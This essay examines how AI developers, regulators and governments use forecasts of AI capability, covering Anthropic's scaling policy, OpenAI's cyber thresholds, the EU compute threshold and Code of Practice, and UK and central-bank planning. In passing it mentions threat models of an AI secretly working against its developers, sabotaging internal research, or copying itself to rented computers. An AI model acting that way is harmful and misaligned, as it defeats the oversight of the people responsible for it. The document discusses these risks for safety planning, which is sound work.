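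Effective compute is a neater measure than calendar time, but it leaves out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better prompts, further training on particular tasks and software that lets the model use tools. Anthropic had no way to convert these into effective compute, so it counted them in months. Safeguards also take calendar time to build, and faster growth in compute doesn't automatically speed up that work.

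The sixfold buffer did not last. Anthropic's running log of policy updates (2026) describes a review of the first year, in which one set of evaluations had finished three days late, a minor problem. More seriously, the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, because the company's techniques could not produce confident predictions of that kind. Staff relied on observation and rough estimates instead. Anthropic judged the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

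### Forecasting in the developers' policies

Of the three largest developers' policies, only Anthropic's 2025 policy explicitly made forecasting part of each full round of tests. Staff had to forecast informally how much a model's scores would rise before the next round through further training and better ways of drawing out its abilities. Anthropic called these open research questions and hoped to improve the forecasts until they "can be relied upon for risk judgments".

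In the meantime, if staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would treat the model as having crossed it. The officer in charge of the policy could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step when a model was only just below the threshold. Both rules are sensible substitutes for a good forecast, because the first widens the margin when evidence is weak and the second shortens the gap between tests when the margin is thin.

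OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. As METR quotes it, a model at the "High" level significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release. A model at the "Critical" level poses a qualitatively new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even during development, so it has to recognise the danger while it is still building the model.

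The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute and for forecasts that would give OpenAI time to prepare safeguards. The second version, from April 2025, sets no fixed interval and mentions forecasting only in passing. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold OpenAI's existing safeguards do not cover. Deciding what is plausible takes some kind of forecast, but OpenAI does not have to publish one.

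Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which uses the term "Critical Capability Levels" for its thresholds, comes closest to the formula above. Under the February 2025 version, the company runs early warning evaluations with an alert threshold, set to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of evaluations. If progress is too fast for the existing buffer, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold. Google DeepMind must assume a rate of progress to set that threshold, but the framework doesn't give a number for it.

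| Policy | When the developer tests or reports | Early warning | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of other improvements | Model must be well below the threshold; checkpoint for AI research | Informal forecast up to the next round |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much stronger models | No numerical buffer | No duty to forecast between tests |
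| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | When a deployment could plausibly reach a threshold | High level below Critical | Passing mention |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Regular rounds, more often if progress speeds up | Alert threshold below the critical level | Implied by the alert, not published |

None of these policies requires a developer to state the year it expects to cross a threshold, although the EU's Code of Practice calls for dated estimates.

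### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. In the post explaining the decision, Anthropic (2026) still credits the old version with getting ASL-3 safeguards built and encouraging competitors to adopt similar policies. But it was much harder than the company had expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the same tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

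It also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the study finished. This is another example of the testing gap, since a study that takes longer than one or two doubling times measures a model that customers have stopped using. Better studies are more likely to have this problem because they tend to take longer.

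Anthropic also doubted that it could, on its own, build the safeguards its higher thresholds required. RAND's strictest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible" according to RAND's report. If a developer cannot build the safeguard, no amount of warning would help, and the if-then commitment would become a promise to stop. Anthropic decided it could not make that promise without knowing what its competitors would do.

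Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its duty to delay a model depends partly on other companies. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay the model as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It must also delay if its safeguards are worse than its competitors' and it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have good ones. It may pause in other situations but has not promised to.

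Because the policy includes the word "soon", it still depends on a forecast, in this case of other companies' models, which Anthropic knows less about than its own. The duty also weakens as progress speeds up, because if several companies expect to reach the threshold within months of each other, none of them can have clear evidence of a long lead.

Opinion on the rewrite is divided. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make later agreements between developers and governments harder. He credits the company with announcing the change before it reached the point of breaking them. Karnofsky, who once argued for if-then commitments, advocated the new approach from inside Anthropic and now considers the specific commitments a mistake. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, also prefers honesty about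 constraints to commitments that a company would not keep, but says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that its final verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how competitors respond.

Zvi is right about the drawback, because a promise that a company withdraws when it becomes burdensome cannot do much to reassure a competitor considering the same promise. Still, the old version would have required Anthropic to act on test results it could not interpret, and the rewrite at least makes that difficulty public. The rewrite is in some tension with ordinary risk management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual order, in which an organisation settles its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risks. Anthropic still names its thresholds in advance but leaves open which evaluations will show that a model has crossed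 them.

#### Dates in the roadmap

The rewrite dropped the clause on forecasts between tests but added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic says in introducing it that it expects capabilities to improve rapidly and that its preparedness must improve quickly as well. According to a follow-up post, also called *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company thought automated AI research could arrive as soon as early 2027 and chose its goals with that date in mind. The red-teaming target of 1 January 2027 is consistent with that timing.

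Anthropic's "as soon as" date was an early one from the range it considered possible, which it used as a planning assumption and not as its most likely estimate. It is prudent to assume fast progress when planning safeguards, but slower progress when buying compute. The goals are not binding, but anyone can check whether Anthropic met them by the date, which outsiders could not do with an informal forecast kept inside the company.

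#### A threshold that contains a forecast

The current policy also has a threshold for automated AI research that depends partly on forecasts of the rate of progress. One way to cross it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

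Doubling the rate means a year brings as much progress as two years did before. In Anthropic's example, effective compute that normally grows ninefold in a year would grow 81-fold. For a time horizon, the same change would cut a four-month doubling time to two months. Growth between six-monthly tests would then rise from 2.8 times to 8 times, so the alarm for a 40-hour danger level would have to be set at 5 hours instead of 14. Once a model crosses this threshold, the warning time for every other threshold therefore shrinks. Anthropic similarly warns that automated AI research could cause all the other threats to develop very quickly.

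METR's October estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic was slightly below two, with an interval reaching well above two. METR may not have used the same baseline as the policy, so its estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. It does suggest that even a numerical threshold can leave the kind of ambiguity Anthropic met in biology. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026, and admits that it has been difficult to define measurably. Under the July wording, a steady rate of progress does not meet the threshold, even if AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

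At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had chosen to pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause gives Anthropic more time to guard against misuse by customers, but it does much less to reduce the danger of an AI system sabotaging the company's own research, because Anthropic can keep using unreleased models internally.

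### OpenAI's seven months from High to Critical

OpenAI's cyber thresholds show how quickly a developer can use up its warning levels. The High threshold roughly means that a model removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The Critical threshold includes models that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help.

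| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| 5 February | It treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution |
| 7 August | It cannot rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra is Critical |
| 1 September | Astra is its first model at the Critical level |
| 3 September | It begins releasing Astra to selected customers |

The dates come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) and *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and from news reports at the time.

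Just over six months passed between the first High model and the warning about Critical. A developer that tested only twice a year could have found a High model in one round and a possibly Critical one in the next. OpenAI tests major models as it develops them, so it had more chances to notice. But the High level gave very little warning for safeguards that take longer than half a year. If OpenAI had begun a project on 5 February that took as long as Anthropic's red-teaming effort, the project would have finished around 22 September, three weeks after OpenAI classified Astra as Critical.

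The formula would not have predicted this interval. At a four-month doubling time, horizons would have grown a little more than threefold between February and September, but the definitions of High and Critical don't specify how many doublings separate them. Announcement dates are also only a rough guide to when the abilities appeared. OpenAI was being cautious, so GPT-5.3-Codex may have been below the High level in February, in which case the real interval was shorter.

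The commitment worked well in some respects. OpenAI did not need to know in advance that a Critical model would arrive in the summer of 2026. When the evidence appeared, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, and it limited access to the model's full cyber abilities at release. The first release came two days after the announcement, which was hardly enough time to prepare those limits, so OpenAI must have started earlier, presumably because it expected to need them.

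The August pause is less reassuring because some internal work on Astra evidently lacked the controls that OpenAI wanted once it thought the model might be Critical. At that level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development. If OpenAI had assumed in February that Critical might be only six months away and set a date for the stronger controls, that date would have been useful even if Critical had turned out to be further away.

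### Choosing research for the time available

Safeguards that nobody knows how to build yet need research first, and researchers have to choose projects without knowing how long they have. Suppose a project is worth *V* if it finishes before the dangerous system arrives and nothing if it finishes later. If *F*(*t*) is the probability that the system arrives within *t* years, a project lasting *t* years has an expected value of

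$$V\,(1 - F(t))$$

In a hypothetical example, a safety team chooses between a one-year project worth 4 and a four-year project worth 10, and either is worth nothing if the forecast capability arrives before it is finished. If the chance of arrival is 10% within one year and 50% within four, the expected value is 3.6 for the short project and 5 for the long one. If the chances are 20% and 80%, the expected values are 3.2 and 2. A 50% chance of arrival within four years is therefore not enough to rule out long research when its value is large. The forecast matters most to a team that is nearly indifferent between two projects.

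In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety research. They are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They also assume that developers will keep using roughly the current methods, that AI will keep improving beyond the human level, and that AI may speed up its own development. They expect capabilities to grow without large jumps relative to inputs such as computation and research effort.

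Because the timeline could be short, they conclude that their safety work should be "anytime", meaning that the company could put it into practice quickly whenever needed. They therefore concentrate on measures that fit the way developers already train and run models, such as using AI to improve human oversight, and monitoring that catches harmful actions even if training has failed to give the model good aims.

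Shah and colleagues assume that AI progress will have no large jumps, which allows researchers to learn from today's models. If next year's systems are similar enough to this year's, researchers can test a safeguard, find its faults and improve it before the stakes rise. But the assumption is that progress will be smooth per unit of input, not per month. If AI speeds up research, many units of input may fit into one month, and people may have little time to react. Shah and colleagues see this as a reason to have AI do more of the safety work too, which helps only if researchers can trust the AI systems that do it.

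In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, asked what developers should do if AI could take over the work of leading AI researchers by about 2027. At a minimum, he wanted to ensure that nobody steals the model's weights and that the first AI to speed up safety research substantially is not secretly working against its developers. He therefore prioritised security, monitoring, and keeping models' written reasoning readable and faithful to how they reach their answers. He put research into models' internal workings in a second tier because, although it could prove very valuable, he did not want the minimum plan to depend on a breakthrough arriving in time.

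The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had worked on the theory of aligning AI for two decades, drew a different conclusion from short timelines. In 2023 it decided that its technical research would probably not succeed in time, and moved towards policy and public communication. It now wants governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to halt dangerous AI projects. Hobbhahn thinks that a few years of practical work might be enough and the institute does not, so they could disagree about what to do even if they agreed about the date.

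Each choice has drawbacks if the forecast is wrong. Work tied to current training methods will lose much of its value if developers abandon them, and a field that drops every project longer than two years will have little to offer if dangerous systems arrive in 2040. The risks are unequal, though, because better monitoring is useful on the models that companies run now. A team that chose it for a 2027 deadline will have produced something useful even if dangerous systems have not arrived by then. If they do arrive in 2027, a half-finished theory may be useless unless AI systems can complete it faster than people could.

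## How regulators and governments use forecasts in rules, budgets and risk registers

A safety team can rearrange its research within months when a forecast changes, but a government usually needs several institutions to agree before it can change a number in law or a seven-year budget. Old forecasts can therefore keep shaping public policy after forecasters have abandoned them. They can also be hard to spot, because governments seldom state the rate of progress they assumed when setting a legal threshold or review period.

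### The EU's compute threshold

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51, quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks. The Act defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations).

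Compute is convenient to regulate because a developer can calculate it before training begins, so nobody has to wait for test results, which may be ambiguous, as Anthropic found with its biology tests. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or of learning that it will cross it.

The definition of high impact capabilities changes as AI improves, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. The threshold could only identify the most advanced models while the frontier stayed near it. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model to exceed it. By June 2025, Epoch AI, which tracks how developers train their models, had counted more than 30 such models, using estimates where developers had not published figures. The best models were by then well ahead of GPT-4, so the presumption covered many that were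 no longer at the frontier.

The threshold also drifts in the other direction, because better training methods let a smaller model do what once took a large one. Anthropic's example of normal progress has effective compute growing ninefold a year. Suppose that a factor of three comes from larger training runs and another factor of three from better methods. If a run of 10^25 operations marks the frontier in year 0, then *t* years later

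$$\text{frontier run} = 10^{25} \times 3^{t}, \qquad \text{run that matches the old frontier} = \frac{10^{25}}{3^{t}}$$

After three years, the largest training runs use 27 times the threshold compute. By then, a developer can match the original frontier model with about 3.7 × 10^23 operations, a 27th of the threshold, so the presumption would not apply. This had begun to happen within two years of GPT-4. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, competed with leading models, although outside estimates put its training compute at about a third of the threshold.

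The Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law, although the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block it. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend it, but these two changes require opposite corrections. A higher threshold would release older and weaker models from the extra duties but miss more of the efficient new ones. A lower threshold would catch the efficient models along with many harmless ones.

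Officials therefore need to be able to correct individual cases. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not belong in that class. With these corrections available, the 10^25 threshold is a reasonable first screen, but it would be a poor measure of danger by itself and becomes less accurate each year the Commission does not update it.

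The Act's timetable contains a similar assumption about speed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The table shows how much time horizons would grow during these delays, at the doubling times METR has published or other forecasters have used.

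| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (wait for enforcement) | 3.3 times | 8 times | 17 times |
| 24 months (compliance for older models) | 11 times | 64 times | About 290 times |

A two-year delay is inconvenient at the slowest of these rates, but with task length doubling every four months, the successors to the models of early 2025 will handle tasks 64 times as long by the time the Commission finishes bringing those models into compliance. The long deadline is sensible because it applies only to older models, and new ones had to comply from the start. The year without enforcement was riskier because it covered the newest models during a period of fast progress.

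### The dates that the EU asks developers for

The AI Act leaves the details of these duties to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and developers may choose to sign. The European Commission (2025) published the code on 10 July 2025 and has since confirmed, together with a board of member states' representatives, that following it is an adequate way to show compliance. The code's safety chapter comes closer to requiring a dated capability forecast than any company policy does.

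The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to write a safety and security framework that divides each major risk into *systemic risk tiers*, which are defined levels of risk that a model may reach. At least one tier must be higher than any the company's models have reached. Under Measure 1.1, the framework must also estimate when the company reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached.

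The company must make a separate estimate for each risk it has defined tiers for. If its best model is at the second tier for cyberattacks and the first for biological weapons, it must give the EU's AI Office one estimate of when it will pass the second cyber tier and another for the first biological tier. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other developers. It must justify each estimate and explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

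Signatories to the Code also accept that they should extrapolate current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. Once a model is on the market, they must review their frameworks at least every 12 months, and each review must consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months.

A year is a long time between reviews given the pace of AI progress in 2026. OpenAI went from its first High model in cyber to its first Critical one in less than seven months. A developer that estimated when it would reach the next tier at the start of such a period, then waited for the annual review, would have reached that tier before checking the estimate again. The Code requires an earlier review if a company has reasonable grounds to think its framework will become inadequate, for example because a model is likely to develop materially different capabilities. This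 helps only if someone at the company follows the forecast between reviews.

#### What a useful estimate would contain

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for companies that want to comply. Its section on timelines has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the date on which a developer will exceed the highest tier it has reached so far, along with spaces for the justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty.

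The template's cyber tier is precise enough to show how a company could fill in these blanks. A model reaches it if it can solve, half the time, security challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. If a developer's best model can manage one-hour challenges, that length would have to double three times, which would take about 9 months at the 89-day rate, 12 months at the four-month rate and 21 months at the seven-month rate. If the developer considers these a fair spread of possibilities, it could enter them as its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. It would still have to explain why trends that METR measured largely on software tasks should hold for cyberattacks.

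Under the template, before a developer builds a model at this tier, it must have security strong enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the model. If building that security takes a year, a developer that plans for the 50th percentile has to start today, and one that plans for the 10th percentile is already three months late. The estimate is useful even though its range spans a year, because each month of delay makes it more likely that the model will be ready before the security is.

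METR wrote the template in August 2025, and the best models have since gone well past eight hours on METR's software tasks. A developer with such a model has to define a higher tier and start the estimate again, which is difficult if its tests cannot reliably measure the higher tier.

#### What companies have published

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, borrows heavily from the Code. The company promises a full assessment of systemic risk at least once a year. It reviews risk tiers, adds safety margins and includes forecasts of general trends among its possible sources of information. But the document gives no date, range or probability for passing a higher tier, and it does not spell out the tiers themselves.

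xAI considers scenarios in which people lose control of AI speculative and hard to assign probabilities to. That is a fair reason to avoid a precise date, but the Code lets companies give a wide range and asks them to describe their uncertainty, so it does not excuse them from making an estimate.

xAI may have kept its commitment despite the missing dates. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where one is needed to reduce risk. xAI may therefore have sent the office estimates that it left out of the public version. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discussed earlier do not require a date for crossing a threshold either, though these companies may also have given the AI Office more than they published.

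Public frameworks also tend to fall short in other ways. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them against practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median company scored 18%. A framework that matched the best company's score on each criterion would have reached 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting what others already do.

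The Code itself contributes to vague estimates. *Global AI Governance Overview* criticises it for giving companies too little guidance on how to turn its requirements into working risk management. For example, Measure 1.1 requires companies to estimate timelines but does not prescribe a method or percentile, or require them to check later how accurate their estimates were. A developer could give a well-justified range of one to ten years that is too wide for the AI Office to use in planning.

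If the signatories comply, however, the office can compare several developers' private estimates and keep the old versions. Unlike the public, it could then work out whose forecasts had been too early or too late.

### A forecast in a budget speech

The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time, and the next one will run from 2028 to 2034. Most of the forecasts in the first section's table are for 2034 or earlier, so officials who began planning that budget in 2025 had to take some view of how AI would develop, even if only that nobody could predict it.

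Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gave a much more definite view in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (May 2025). She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but that the Commission now expected this to happen in 2026.

Von der Leyen used the claim to argue for a more flexible budget. The EU allocated 90% of its current budget in advance, based on plans from 2019 and 2020, and the flexible parts have been worth less than 4%. On a budget of roughly €1.2 trillion, that is under €48 billion over seven years, or about €7 billion a year for wars, floods, pandemics and new technologies together. She said it was impossible to determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, so the EU had to be able to move money quickly.

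Her case for flexibility did not need the forecast, because she also cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, its use of energy supplies as blackmail and floods in Italy, none of which was planned for in the budget. It is also odd to predict human-like reasoning within a year or so and then say that nobody can know where technology is going. The second statement supports a flexible budget much better than the first. If the Commission had been confident about 2026, it could have proposed spending on the consequences straight away.

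#### The scientists' letter

In November 2025, 73 scientists from Europe, the UK and North America asked von der Leyen to withdraw the claim. Their open letter, published by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, attributed the claim to marketing by technology companies' chief executives, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Anthropic's prediction of Nobel-level AI by late 2026 or early 2027 was a claim of this kind.

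The scientists wanted the Commission to scrutinise companies' claims about their products and seek impartial evidence. One of them, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, warned that repeating hype during a dangerous bubble could lead to harmful policies and wasted public money, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

A Commission spokesperson replied that progress had been faster than older forecasts suggested, and that plans should not be tied to forecasts made five or ten years earlier. The spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, and described responsible planning as "preparing for different scenarios".

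The spokesperson's position is better than the one in the speech, but it changes the claim. Von der Leyen had said what the Commission expected, whereas the spokesperson described this as one scenario among several, which needs much less evidence. "Approach human reasoning" is looser than "human-level AI", but few listeners would have taken "we expect this" to mean that it was one possibility to prepare for.

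The evidence supports the spokesperson's version. Ajeya Cotra's median in 2020 was around 2050, and by early 2026 the Metaculus date had moved from about 2070 to about 2033. Forecasts had therefore moved earlier by decades, as the Commission said, but 2026 was still at the very early end.

The scientists were right that a budget should not be based on claims by people who sell the product. Chief executives know about models that outsiders have not seen, so their forecasts deserve some weight, but the Commission could have presented them alongside the surveys and crowd forecasts that were publicly available. The resulting range of forecasts would have suited the Commission's argument.

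No one can settle who was right about 2026, because von der Leyen did not attach a test to "approach human reasoning". By late 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take skilled people days, but METR found it noticeably worse at work that needed judgement. The Commission's defenders can cite the first result and its critics the second. An institution preparing its next budget also cannot learn from a forecast that nobody can score.

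Flexible budgets have drawbacks, whatever happens with AI. Farmers, regions and researchers can plan around money that the EU has promised them for seven years, and they lose some of that security if the Commission can redirect it. The Commission would also gain influence, so the governments and members of parliament who have to approve a budget have good reason to look closely at a dramatic forecast from an institution that wants more discretion.

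### Productivity in national budgets

National budget offices use AI forecasts much more cautiously. They need to estimate tax revenue, which depends on future productivity, so they care about how AI spreads through the economy and have little direct use for forecasts of when a capability will first exist.

The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility is an independent forecaster whose figures determine whether the government is meeting its own borrowing rules. In November 2025 it cut its assumption for medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year. Its forecast that month included some allowance for AI, as did the US Congressional Budget Office's February 2026 outlook. Each allowance added no more than a few tenths of a percentage point to annual growth.

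Even tenths of a percentage point of annual growth matter to a finance ministry. The UK economy is worth about £3 trillion a year. If AI raised annual growth from 1.0% to 1.2%, the economy would be about £31 billion larger after five years than at 1.0% growth. With taxes at a little over a third of national income, the government would collect around £11 billion more that year. If AI added a full percentage point to annual growth, the economy would be £159 billion larger after five years and the extra tax would be about £57 billion.

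An independent budget office has good reason to be slow to adopt the second figure, because a chancellor would find it very attractive. A government that spends £57 billion that never arrives has to borrow, raise taxes or cut services at short notice, while an unexpected gain of that size is easier to handle. Budget offices therefore have the same reason as Anthropic's compute buyers to plan on less growth than the boldest forecasts imply.

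This caution is consistent with fast progress in capability. When factories first adopted electricity, a five-year budget forecast would have been right to leave out most of the eventual gains. But a security ministry would be wrong to read the OBR's small number as an official view that AI will not change much, because a model can help somebody attack a power station long before it raises national productivity.

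### The UK's risk assessment

Governments also keep lists of emergencies they should be ready for. In the UK, officials estimate the likelihood and impact of each risk in the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies a public register. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year.

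The likelihood floor is low enough to include many AI risks. Suppose officials see a 10% chance that a certain dangerous capability will exist within two years, and a 1% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe in that period. The combined chance is 1 in 1,000 over two years, or about 1 in 2,000 a year, which is 50 times the floor. But the 10% and the 1% are hard to estimate. The whole procedure depends on a likelihood estimate, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that experts disagree too widely about advanced AI for such an estimate to deserve much weight.

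The two-year limit is a more serious obstacle, because AI forecasts can move by several years in a few months. Eli Lifland's median date for an Automated Coder was early 2032 at the start of 2026 and mid-2030 in April, both more than two years away. By November, he and his colleagues thought the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. An official who applied the two-year limit to the median of each forecast would have set the matter aside in January and found in November that it might be only months away.

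Median forecasts are a bad guide to which risks belong on the list. A median of 2032 is compatible with a substantial chance that a capability arrives before 2028, and a two-year risk assessment ought to include that early risk. Officials could keep the time limit and still catch such risks if they asked how likely a capability is to arrive within two years, instead of first asking when it is most likely to arrive.

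A short window has advantages. Nobody can estimate likelihoods well over ten years, and a list of every conceivable danger would not help anyone set priorities. But some preparations take longer than two years. A government that wants the legal power to shut down a data centre, and staff trained to judge when to use it, may need to start before the danger qualifies for the assessment.

Mengesha and colleagues also object that the UK treats AI as a chronic driver, a slow trend that makes other risks worse, when AI could also cause an emergency directly. Planning for a cyberattack that AI has made more likely is worthwhile, but it does not establish who would be in charge if a developer's model copied itself to rented computers and had to be stopped.

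They draw a parallel with pandemics. Influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, so the government had correctly identified the general type of disaster. But its preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, which was central to how COVID-19 spread. A later official review recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios. The example shows that a government can rank risks well and still prepare poorly, but it is not evidence of how likely any AI emergency is.

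#### Five worlds for 2030

The UK government's separate exercise, *AI Scenarios 2030*, looks further ahead. It describes five possible worlds, including "Take-off" and "Slow Burn". Officials can consider a scenario without first agreeing on its likelihood, so the exercise can include possibilities that the risk assessment filters out.

The scenarios and the risk assessment have opposite weaknesses. Mengesha and colleagues point out that *AI Scenarios 2030* describes what the world might be like but says little about what the government would need to be able to do. They compared its five scenarios with their own collection of AI emergencies, which covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the concentration of power. On a first pass, every emergency could occur in at least two scenarios, although most fitted Take-off better than Slow Burn.

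If that result holds, a minister cannot dismiss any of these emergencies just by rejecting one of the government's scenarios. But the result is tentative, because the researchers made the comparison themselves and deliberately collected severe cases. They propose planning around the abilities a government would need across many scenarios, as the UK already does for other emergencies.

Congress gave a similar task to the US military in the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, which directed the Pentagon to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee is to study how AI may advance beyond today's systems, including towards AGI, and how the Pentagon should respond. The UK's two-year rule, by contrast, tends to discourage looking beyond existing systems.

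### Central banks

Central banks have long planned for events they cannot predict. They test whether commercial banks could survive a severe recession, for example, without forecasting one. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, applied this approach to AI in *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June 2026. She called scenario analysis "key" and told her audience to expect more surprises from the technology (Breeden, 2026).

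She began with METR's time horizons, which she said were doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. She thought advances in finding software vulnerabilities in the spring of 2026 suggested that the pace might be faster still. METR's seven-month figure is an average over several years, not the rate in 2019, but that does not weaken her conclusion that a regulator should prepare for acceleration.

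Breeden then named four things that will determine how AI affects the financial system, and when:

| Channel | What is uncertain |
|---|---|
| Capability | Whether models learn to improve themselves |
| Capacity | Whether the supply of compute keeps up with capability and demand |
| Diffusion | Which industries and tasks adopt AI |
| Finance | How borrowing and share sales pay for the investment |

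Most public discussion of AI timelines is about the first row, but a central bank also has to worry about the last. The two can cause trouble in opposite circumstances. If capabilities advance quickly, criminals may get better tools for attacking banks, whereas if AI disappoints investors, the companies that borrowed to build data centres may be unable to repay. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had concluded in April that large technology companies were still funding most construction from their own cash and equity, but that debt was growing fast and in complex new forms. A fall in AI-related asset prices could therefore do more damage than before.

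#### From a forecast to a deadline

Cyberattacks were Breeden's most immediate concern. AI can find weaknesses in software that banks then have to patch. She said that openly available models may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months, and that attackers can remove the open models' safeguards. Once a closed model can find a new class of weakness, banks and their suppliers therefore have perhaps four to eight months to fix what it finds before anyone can find the same weaknesses with a model they control.

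OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September 2026. If open models followed it with the delay Breeden described, they would reach a comparable level between January and May 2027. This estimate is rough because the delay may be different for cyber skills than for AI in general, and a thief could steal a closed model sooner. But a bank can schedule work around this estimate, which it could not do with a forecast of AGI.

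Patching quickly is also risky, because banks that hurry to install hundreds of fixes could cause disruption like that of 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Breeden wants authorities to assume a higher likelihood of several firms failing at once and to improve their stress tests accordingly. She also asked whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems from bare machines. One bank could also take over another's basic services in an emergency, as Ukrainian banks arranged to do in 2022.

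Most of these measures would be useful after any serious failure, whether or not AI had caused it. They are also expensive, and an estimate of how likely an attack is would help a regulator decide how much to require. Breeden asked what would happen if the next surprise put the latest capabilities in the hands of bad actors, or if models became harder to evaluate and control, but she gave no numbers or dates for either.

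Trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for low-risk jobs such as research, but Breeden thinks this could change quickly. If many AI agents reacted to the same event in the same way, they could turn a fall in prices into a crash. The Bank of England is working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, a body owned by central banks, on more detailed simulations of financial markets to find out which features of an agent's design make this herding more likely.

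With an experiment of this kind, researchers can learn which designs are dangerous without forecasting when AI agents will dominate trading. They can also test possible remedies, such as a switch that halts AI trading across the whole market. But they can run the simulation only with current models, so they still have to guess what future agents will be like.

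## Whether and why one organisation plans on several scenarios

A supervisor such as the Bank of England can prepare both for AI that advances quickly and for AI that disappoints investors, because it does not have to choose between them. An organisation that orders chips, sets a budget or schedules safety tests has to choose one planning assumption for each decision, and its departments may choose different ones.

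No published survey, audit or set of interviews appears to compare the assumptions of different departments inside an AI developer or a government. The closest is the questionnaire behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. Its 34 questions cover whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams, but none of these topics concerns the future that a company budgets for.

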